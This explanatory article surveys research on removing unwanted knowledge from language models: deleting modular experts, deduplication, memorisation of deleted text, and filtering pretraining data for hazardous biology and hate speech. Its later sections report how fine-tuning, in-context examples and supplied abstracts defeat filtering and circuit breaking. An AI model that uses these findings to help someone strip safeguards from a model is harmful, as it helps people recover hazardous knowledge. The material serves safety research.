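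At this size, a JavaScript seed corpus was also worse than no seed corpus. Experts that started from random weights reached 18.2 on the same domains, better than both the StackOverflow and JavaScript versions. Li and colleagues did not test deletion on these experts. Averaging the experts' weights fails without a seed phase, but it is hard to see why a developer who plans to run an ensemble would use a seed corpus of pure code.

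A good seed corpus is one that a model can learn general English from and that contains nothing the developer may later want to delete. Wikipedia met both requirements fairly well. But the developer has to decide in advance which sources are doubtful. The parenting forum, for instance, might have seemed harmless to someone assembling the seed corpus, and leaving out every source that might cause trouble would push the developer towards the less useful corpora.

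### What the rise in perplexity leaves open

Li and colleagues had no retrained reference model, and how much this matters depends on the seed. If the conditions for exact removal hold, the remaining experts already serve as that reference. The rise in perplexity then measures only how much the deleted expert had improved on the others' predictions. It can't reveal a failure to forget, because the remaining experts retain nothing from the deleted data.

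The pooled seed still held traces of a deleted domain, and a reference model would have helped measure them. Each domain would have needed a new seed model trained on the other seven, followed by seven experts. Without these, nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 83% for Branch-Train-Merge. C4 is an unclear case, because a crawl of the public web probably includes some of the same pages as WebText and RealNews.

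A JavaScript seed contains no Reddit comments, but it also teaches very little English, so the remaining experts might predict Reddit badly for either reason. Li and colleagues' results on eight further domains, for which no version had an expert, help separate the two. Changing from the pooled seed to Wikipedia raised perplexity by only 2% on those domains but by 11% on deleted domains, so general weakness probably explains little of that difference. Changing from Wikipedia to JavaScript raised perplexity by 7% on the further domains and 11% on the deleted ones, so much of the apparent extra forgetting with JavaScript may simply reflect a worse model.

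A larger rise is not necessarily better, because a model that predicts all text badly will also predict the deleted text badly. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found an extreme case when they retested DEMix on children's stories sorted by topic. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same log-perplexity. On topics that the model was supposed to lack, DEMix scored 0.26, against 0.78 for models trained on filtered data. This would suggest excellent forgetting if DEMix had not scored only 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues blame the very unequal amounts of text per topic, which left some experts to learn basic English from very little text. Gururangan and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving every domain an equal share of training.

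Even a well-designed comparison of perplexities is weak evidence of whether a model has forgotten a particular harmful statement. Suppose a test file from the parenting forum has 100,000 tokens, and the outdated advice about babies affects the prediction of 50 of them. If deletion made each of those 50 about 20 times less probable and changed nothing else, the average log-perplexity would rise by 0.0015, and a perplexity of 28.50 would become 28.54. The average would therefore barely change whether the advice vanished or survived. Perplexity could also rise sharply because the model had lost the forum's abbreviations and its habits of quoting earlier posts.

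In their tests on scientific papers, Roland and colleagues guarded against that second problem by including general papers in the text that every model trained on, so that learning how papers are laid out would not count towards the specialist modules' advantage. Neither early experiment had such a control, so the medical expert's advantage may come partly from learning layout, such as the format of reference lists.

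The models' small size may also matter. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that leaving a domain out of training made more difference in the larger ones. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more domain-specific information. If so, the early experiments may understate how much a larger model would lose when an expert is deleted.

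Shi and colleagues later deleted the news expert from FlexOlmo, whose public model alone has 7 billion parameters. Instead of measuring perplexity, they gave the model the opening of a news article and had another language model grade the continuation. Deletion lowered the score and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. However, the public model, trained on text filtered to exclude news, scored 76.0 on this task, compared with 77.7 for the news expert alone and 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo model. Most of the ability to write a passable news story evidently came from other text, so deleting the news expert could not remove it.

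*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes deleting selected experts from mixture-of-experts models and then testing the models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In one model, this lowered the biology score by 15.1 percentage points, to 64.3%, and a general knowledge score by only 1.0 point. The biology score was still far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers also deleted the same number of randomly chosen experts, in five separate trials, to check whether the choice of experts mattered.

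## How does overlap between domains keep deleted material in the model?

When a developer deletes the forum expert, text from the forum's posts may remain elsewhere. A newspaper may have quoted a post, another site may have reposted a whole thread, and a blogger may have reworded the advice about babies. These documents have other provenance labels, so they go to other experts or into the seed corpus and stay there after the deletion. Li and colleagues acknowledged such overlap but left its effect to future work.

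### What the labels leave out

Many of the 64 training domains of the largest Branch-Train-Merge model are closely related to one another. The table lists five domains that a developer might delete and related ones that would remain, with each domain's share of the whole corpus.

| Deleted domain | Related domains that remain |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers (0.6%) | Medicine (5.2%), biology (4.7%) |
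| RealNews (5.2%) | C4 (5.2%), OpenWebText (3.4%), 2021 news crawl (0.5%), newswire sentences (0.4%) |
| Amazon reviews (1.1%) | Six sets of Amazon reviews by product type (4.1% in total) |
| Supreme Court opinions (0.1%) | US court opinions (5.5%) |
| Reddit comments (13.0%) | Gaming subreddits (0.1%), sports subreddits (0.1%) |

Deleting the COVID-19 expert to remove knowledge of how viruses spread would leave behind about 16 times as much text on medicine and biology. Some domains are also less separate than their labels imply. Li and colleagues list the Stories domain under books, but it consists of story-like pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that C4 also comes from.

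Overlap matters most in the seed corpus. A C4 seed doesn't include the datasets labeled RealNews and WebText, but it may contain some of the same web pages, and deleting the news expert cannot remove what the model learned from them. The published deletion results can't show how much overlap there was, because they are averages over eight domains, and overlap affecting two of them might barely change the average.

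Text from an excluded website can still enter a corpus through copies on other sites. RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, excludes every page from wikipedia.org so that developers can add a curated copy of Wikipedia separately. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) found Wikipedia text in the corpus anyway, copied onto other sites. The paper also tested a model trained only on RefinedWeb and found that it best predicted the versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020. The model had therefore learned from Wikipedia even though the exclusion worked as specified.

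### How the remaining experts take over

To measure how far their eight domains overlap, Gururangan and colleagues tested every expert on every domain and compared the results with the number of bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) that each domain shared with the expert's own. Experts did better on domains that shared more bigrams with their own, with a correlation of 0.40. Shared bigrams therefore account for only about 16% of the variation, and much of the rest comes from other kinds of similarity.

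They also recorded the weights that their largest model gave each expert when it processed text from a known domain. Reddit text got about 80% Reddit, 11% WebText and 8% RealNews, and they concluded that the domains were less distinct than they had assumed. If a developer deletes the Reddit expert, the other weights have to add up to 1 again, so each becomes

$$w'_k = \frac{w_k}{1 - w_{\text{Reddit}}}$$

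Dividing by 0.2 multiplies every remaining weight by five:

| | Reddit | WebText | RealNews | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 80% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| After deletion | – | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The published figures are rounded, and recomputing the weights from fresh text could shift them a little. But the model can clearly still continue a Reddit thread, though mostly in the style of a web page or a news article.

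In a Branch-Train-Merge ensemble, these weights would apply directly to the experts' predictions. Suppose the Reddit expert gives some insult a probability of 0.6 as the next word, WebText gives it 0.3, RealNews gives it 0.1 and the others give it almost zero. The ensemble's probability is 0.52 before the deletion and 0.21 after it. The insult is less than half as likely, but WebText's contribution has grown from 0.03 to 0.17, so whatever the WebText expert learned from quoted or reposted Reddit threads now has five times its former effect on the output.

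The effect can be much stronger for a copied passage than these averages suggest. The ensemble gives more weight to experts that have predicted the text well so far, so it tends to favour any remaining expert that has memorised the passage. For example, a news article might have quoted a long Reddit comment in full, and the RealNews expert might have memorised it. If a user types the first 20 tokens of the comment and the RealNews expert gives each one twice the probability that the WebText expert does, the odds in favour of RealNews grow by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. RealNews then gets practically all the weight for the rest of the comment.

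A high weight doesn't prove that an expert has such a copy, though. Gururangan and colleagues found that, before COVID-19 papers had their own expert, the model spread them across the medical expert and the two news experts. Both news corpora predate the pandemic, so the news experts could not have learned about COVID-19 from them. Those experts presumably got their weight by predicting ordinary formal English well. The weights show which experts will take over after a deletion, but a developer has to search their training text to find out what they learned.

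### Copies that survive deduplication

Developers already search for copies, mainly to avoid wasting computation on repeated text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical process that runs across all sources at once, so it could in principle find a forum post in a web crawl. It has three stages:

1. Remove documents that are exactly identical.
2. Break the rest into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, and flag pairs of documents that appear to share many of them.
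3. For each flagged pair, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. If there are few enough, delete one document.

When two sources contain the same document, a ranking of the sources determines which copy is deleted. If the web crawl ranks above the forum, the process drops the forum's copy of a post and keeps the crawl's. If that copy is in the seed corpus of a modular model, deleting an expert later would not remove what the model learned from it. A developer who wants to be able to remove a domain should therefore rank it above the seed corpus.

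Training datasets contain many copies of the same documents. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes combining 152 open datasets, many of which largely duplicated one another because they came from the same crawls. Deduplication across all of them removed 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents. Held also warns that labels can mislead, since a file marked as training data may contain a benchmark's test questions. The team sorted its documents into 40 topics by content. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model of the same name trained partly on 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, and reports that exact matching alone removed about 17% of documents but missed copies with small formatting changes.

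Later stages catch many of those, but several kinds of copy get through:

- **Quotations.** A news article that quotes one forum post is mostly new text, so comparing whole documents won't match it to the post. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about quoted text, copied code and page templates.
- **Trivial variants.** C4's creators removed repeated spans of three sentences, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that shared such a span and differed only in their spacing.
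- **Paraphrases and translations.** *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes removing benchmark questions by searching for shared runs of eight tokens, acknowledges that this method cannot find a question that someone has reworded or translated.

Text that many people have copied is especially hard to remove. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on the original C4 corpus with models trained on a version without exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages repeated fewer than 35 times in the original corpus. It made no difference among those repeated more than about 100 times, probably because so many slightly different copies remained.

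Slightly reworded copies of a text reinforce one another. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of an artificial passage in a model's training text and tested whether they could tell that the model had learned it. Their test scored 0.90 when the copies were identical, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only to 0.87. A viral post slightly reworded on dozens of sites could therefore leave nearly as strong a trace as exact copies.

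### Completing a passage after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a developer removes specific passages and retrains from scratch. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When given the first 25 tokens of each training document, the model produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the training text and trained a new model on the rest.

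The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. One was a standard definition of dyslexia. Others came from templates, such as a genealogy site's page on the history of a surname, which reads the same for every family. The researchers picked a few of these passages at random and found near-duplicates of every one in the original training text.

Stricter deletion helped, but it discarded far more text. The strictest version removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model then completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. This filter discarded 31% of the training text, whereas exact deletion had discarded 0.05%.

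The 40% figure would probably be much lower for ordinary forum posts. The researchers chose passages that the first model had already memorised, and these tend to be passages that many documents repeat. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model, many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A model is unlikely to reproduce a deleted post word for word if nobody quoted it, but it might reproduce a popular slogan or a much-copied piece of medical advice.

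Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reconstruct a text from damaged copies. They took passages of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 versions of each, replacing random tokens with nonsense. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce one passage exactly even when half the tokens had been replaced. Larger models generally did better at such tasks. People wouldn't produce copies like these by accident, but they do produce partial quotations and bad transcriptions.

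The retrained model in the main experiment is a reference model, the usual standard for data-level forgetting. It produced the exact passages even though it had never trained on them. A deletion can therefore fully meet that standard while the model still repeats a deleted post, if a variant of the post remains in the training text. For this reason, Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a harmful passage.

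### What "disjoint domains" would have to mean

Disjoint domains can be defined in at least three ways, depending on what the developer wants the model to forget. Let *D* be the deleted domain and *R* all the remaining text, including the seed corpus.

**Documents.** No passage in *R* is a copy or near-copy of a passage in *D*. A developer can check this by comparing texts, but has to decide how long a passage is and how similar two passages must be to count as near-copies. The results on five-token matches show how much harmless text a strict rule removes, while a loose rule leaves reposts in *R*.

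**Facts.** This condition requires that nothing in *R* state any fact the developer wants to remove. The developer has to list those facts first, because it would be unreasonable to require that *R* and *D* share no facts. A parenting forum and a medical journal, for example, both mention that babies sleep. Checking the condition then means finding every statement of a listed fact in *R*, in any wording or language.

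Methods that match wording do badly at finding text that teaches the same thing in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for duplicates of programming test problems. They counted a training document as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. They found duplicates for every problem in a set of basic Python exercises and for 76% of a set of harder competition problems. The standard removal methods together caught 0.6% of the duplicates for the exercises and 10.9% of those for the competition problems. Medical facts may be easier to find than programming problems when they include a distinctive name, but advice about how to lay a baby down can be given entirely in ordinary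 words.

**Skills.** This condition requires that a model trained on *R* alone be no better at the unwanted task than the developer will accept. It depends on what a model learns from the text as a whole, so the developer can't check it by comparing documents and has to train a model on *R* and test it. For the hate speech, the skill is writing abuse, which a model might learn from Reddit comments, novels or court opinions that quote threats.

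Spiesberger and colleagues found some evidence that skills can spread between documents. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Removing the second half from the training text would have done little to stop the model from improving on those puzzles, because the first half taught the same skill.

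The same experiments suggest that the problem has limits, since the gains mostly did not extend to other tests of similar abilities. Training on texts that resembled the puzzles in subject, without duplicating them, barely changed the scores. This makes a shared topic between two domains less worrying, as long as they don't also share particular content. The evidence for those puzzles is weak, however, because even the most similar texts in the corpus were not very close to them.

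### Why dates do not remove stale text

Later documents repeat old facts, so stale material can remain in a model even if the developer trains one expert per period and deletes those for older periods, or admits only recent documents to the seed corpus. A page published this year may reproduce a childcare manual from decades ago, or state the old advice about babies in order to warn against it.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They recorded which month's versions each language model they tested predicted best, and called that month the model's effective cutoff. RedPajama's training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. The researchers searched the training text and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from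 before 2023. Most came from web crawls, and even a crawl from 2023 contained versions dating back to 2016.

Deduplication can make this worse. The Pile, another training corpus, deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff in that month. When developers removed the repeated copies and trained again, the cutoff moved earlier, because deduplication had removed identical copies of the newer version but kept older versions from the web that differed just enough not to count as duplicates.

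Dates worked better for news. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on models whose last web crawl was from 2020, using *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication. The models' predictions began to worsen with articles from early 2020, about when their training text ended. Unlike an encyclopaedia entry, a news article on a new event has no earlier versions.

A cutoff date is therefore better at excluding later information than earlier information. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a model that has a separate expert for each period and switches off every expert trained on text written after a question's date. If the dates are accurate, this should keep out later events, because nobody writing in 2015 could report what happened in 2018. Switching off the 2015 expert to remove outdated claims would not work nearly as well, because people writing in 2018 could repeat anything from 2015.

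The Pile's three copies of Wikipedia suggest another approach, adding enough current text to outweigh the old. This changes which version of a fact the model is most likely to give, without anyone having to find every outdated page. The old version stays in the parameters, but that may be acceptable for something like the old advice about babies.

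## How much harmful text does filtering miss, and does the remainder matter?

To keep hate speech from other sites and reposts of the forum's threads out of the seed corpus, a developer needs a filter that classifies documents by their content. Every such filter misclassifies some documents, and deleting experts later won't undo the errors that affect the seed corpus.

### How developers clean a corpus

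Some developers filter text by its source rather than its wording. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers of early models like BERT chose sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and a collection of books. Later developers blocked lists of websites, or collected only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

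Developers who want to judge the text itself have three main tools. A word list uses the least compute. A program drops any document, or just any sentence, that contains a listed word. A trained classifier uses more compute. It is usually a small model that learns from labelled examples and then scores each new document by how likely it is to be harmful. The third option, which uses the most compute, is to give a large language model a written definition of harm and have it review the documents.

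In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared versions of all three for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tried a perplexity-based method, which flagged a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, did best on their test documents, but running it on a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

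The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of harmful documents that the filter keeps, but raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless documents that it removes.

### What a 1% miss rate leaves behind

Suppose a hypothetical seed corpus has one billion documents, 0.1% of which are harmful, and a filter misses 1% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

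| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

The filter leaves 10,000 harmful documents and discards about 10 million harmless ones. Harmless documents make up about 91% of what it removes because the corpus contained far more of them than harmful ones.

Now suppose that a particular fact occurs in 300 of the harmful documents. If the filter misses each document with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* documents survives is

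$$P(\text{none survive}) = (1-m)^n$$

With a miss rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance changes quickly with the miss rate:

| Miss rate | Expected surviving documents | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% |

Real errors aren't independent, though. If the 300 documents were exact copies, the filter would give them all the same score, so there would be a 99% chance that it caught all of them and a 1% chance that it missed all of them. The expected number missed would still be three. Real documents fall between fully independent and identical, because a filter that misses one page written in slang will probably miss others like it.

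A filter of this kind therefore can't show that a large seed corpus contains none of the harmful text, which Li and colleagues' guarantee requires. But it might leave so little that the model never learns the fact. The developer would then get something close to knowledge-level forgetting without meeting the condition for data-level forgetting.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep a language model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, since a user can alter such a model and its developer can't recall it.

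Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a word list. To make the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on worrying topics and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. This left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "canarypox virus". The first stage flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents.

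A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold for removal at 0.0105, just over 1%. In the text for the last stage of training, which had more scientific papers, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, and raising its threshold to 0.5 would have reduced it to 2.02%. Running both stages on all the text took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

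The word list missed about 2% of the harmful documents in the team's test. Most of the test documents were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. When the team added 1,027 harmful web pages, the miss rate fell to 1.8%, but they had chosen those pages from ones the word list had already flagged, so it could hardly miss any. The published rates are consistent with no new misses, since about 194 misses make up 2.0% of the original 9,782 harmful documents and 1.8% of the enlarged set of 10,809. The test therefore doesn't measure how many harmful web pages got through the filter, and a page explaining the same biology in plain words might well have.

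Chen and colleagues found that tests of a classifier can mislead. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write some by answering harmless science questions and harmful weapons questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at telling the two kinds apart. But when they added it as a second step after the small classifier and trained a model on the filtered text, the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

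Hate speech is even harder to filter, because filters disagree about what counts. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two widely used toxicity classifiers on the same web text. The one used to clean the Dolma corpus flagged 2,649 sentences and the one used for the Pile flagged 2,155, but they agreed on only about 950. If every sentence flagged by either classifier really was toxic, the Dolma classifier missed 31% of them and the Pile classifier missed 44%. Some of the flags were surely false alarms, so the true miss rates may be lower, but 1% is not a safe assumption for this kind of text.

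Developers also cannot rely on quality filters, which favour pages that resemble a well-regarded collection. In the same study, one such filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the toxicity filters and word lists had flagged, which raised the share of flagged sentences by about a quarter.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They measured dangerous knowledge by proxy, using 1,273 public multiple-choice questions about virology, gene editing and similar subjects. The answers are harmless in themselves, but someone who knows them is more likely to know dangerous things.

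The questions were easy to answer using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right from the answer options alone. The team dropped those 405 questions. They also used a second format, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing the options together. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

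| Filter on web text | Filter on final 50 billion tokens | Options shown | Options not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The last column shows the average score on four tests of school and professional subjects, common sense and reading. Filtering didn't noticeably harm general ability, and three of the four filtered models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

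The filtered models did no better than guessing without the answer options, but with them they kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would help even a model that knew none of the biology. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the filtered models were just less used to the format, because extra practice on unrelated multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by two points.

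The differences between filters were small. Letting the classifier put back nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage made no consistent difference, so those documents can't have taught the model much of what the test measures.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered their model's score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. At the threshold they chose, filtering caused no significant loss on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology. Neither team's unfiltered model scored very high, though. A model that starts only nine points above guessing can't lose much, and the results may not carry over to one that can answer most of the questions.

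### Fine-tuning and supplying the information

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers about worrying topics. The filtered models remained resistant throughout the 10,000 steps of training, which covered about 300 million tokens. Several hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also taught the filtered models no dangerous biology, though it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards.

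The 10,000 steps are best understood as a budget that an attacker would have to exceed. Doing so would take little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. Good text on the subject may be harder to get. The researchers who made the proxy questions and accompanying papers reported spending over $200,000 on them and a few related sets, and dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Other studies of later training have used different training budgets.

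It's much easier to give the filtered model the information directly in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because they could still understand text about facts they had not learned in training.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text internally, did prevent this. Combining it with filtering gave the best results across most attacks. No combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. An attacker who has the right abstract may not need the model much, though the model could still help a novice understand the abstract.

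### Harms that filtering did not reduce

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make two smaller models from another team comply with harmful requests. One had been trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

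O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge of a virus is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that part can remove the knowledge. A propensity, such as a tendency to write abuse or to comply with any request, needs no precise information, and a model can pick it up from a few examples in the prompt. Two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation seems plausible.

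If it is right, filtering is poorly suited to the forum's hate speech, since insults are made of ordinary words that appear throughout the training text. A filter might reduce how often the model writes abuse unprompted without removing its ability to write abuse.

The outdated medical advice should in principle be easier to remove because it is knowledge, but it is written in everyday words that a word list would miss. A page recommending that babies sleep on their stomachs may also use nearly the same words as a page warning against it, so the filter would have to distinguish recommendations from warnings. The biology filter had a much easier target, since terms like "canarypox virus" rarely appear outside specialized writing.

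### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a harmless article quotes harmful text, a document filter must either keep the quotation or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

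The researchers tried two versions of filtering. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford first identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can describe in words. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". Running the tool on an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, which helps with words like "virus" that can refer to an illness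 or a computer program.

Filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents, while reducing ability in biology less. The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. With both kinds of filtering, scores on two sets of medical exam questions fell to around the level of guessing.

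Token removal also made it easier to teach the model when to refuse. After the same refusal training, it declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This seems to conflict with earlier findings that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that recognising medicine is simpler, because the model only has to detect words it was never trained on. Toxic posts use words the model has often seen in other contexts. Their result is therefore encouraging for filtering out dangerous science but is weak evidence about the forum's hate speech.

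### How little text is enough?

Whether three surviving documents matter depends on how much a model learns from three documents. Most of the available evidence is indirect.

One example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on English-language web pages. Rathi and Radford recall that a few of those pages contained short passages of French, such as a quoted saying. The model still learned some basic French, which its developers could draw out by putting examples in the prompt. A filter that works on whole documents would have classed those pages as English and kept them.

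Rathi and Radford also deliberately made their filter worse by randomly flipping some of its labels. A small increase in errors weakened the filtering considerably when the error rate was low, but less when it was already high. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens and still worked well, so some leakage was tolerable at this scale.

The *Deep Ignorance* results also suggest that a small remainder can be harmless. Some of the relevant biology almost certainly got past the word list, yet the models did no better than guessing when they couldn't see the answer options. They may still have known a few isolated facts that an average over about a thousand questions would hide, so a developer worried about a particular fact would have to test for it directly.

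In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that this could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while Moonshot's current Kimi model has around 3 trillion, so it would be risky to assume that the trend holds at that size.

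Text can also help a model answer questions without containing the relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping to confuse anyone who later tried to extract the real information. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A filter for true and dangerous statements would not have removed such papers.

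### Whom a stricter filter removes

The obvious way to catch more of the missed text is to lower the filter's threshold. Rathi and Radford found that this works even with poor classifiers if the developer can train a larger model, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the harmful text and leaves enough harmless text to learn from. Aggressive filtering also reduced performance in all areas. Across the thresholds they tested, the filter removed between 3% and 50% of tokens.

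The harmless text that a filter removes isn't a random sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of identifiable people that each one removed. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or post-colonial, a category that covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the results for four of the filters.

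| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Four of the five filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of any other group, and the fifth removed mentions of post-colonial women at the highest rate. Much of the difference came from sexual content. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but it leaves some groups less visible in what remains.

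The quality filters removed more mentions of men, but they were poor at finding toxic text. The percentages for the other filters are small, but they come from fairly lenient settings. When a classifier gave a probability, researchers removed a sentence for toxicity only if that probability was at least 80%. A developer aiming for a miss rate of 0.1% would have to remove far more.

Word lists also remove harmless text on ordinary subjects, and they miss abuse that contains none of the listed words. "Sex" was among the five most frequent matches for the C4 list, so that list would remove a forum post asking when a scan can reveal a baby's sex.

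False alarms matter less in a modular design, because the developer can keep every doubtful document out of the seed corpus and still use it to train an expert. The text then remains useful until someone deletes that expert. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar approach for single models, in which the developer releases a filtered version to the public and trains the sensitive material back into a version for trusted users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, which would make adding the material back fairly efficient.

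### What developers report

Most large developers say little about their filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports on ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention removing harmful text from the training data. Others gave the subject a sentence or two. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had publicly mentioned filtering by 2025, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

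In the 2025 model card for its open-weight model, OpenAI says it filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this alongside comments from Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*. Biderman said the big companies could certainly afford such filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data, partly because of competition and copyright.

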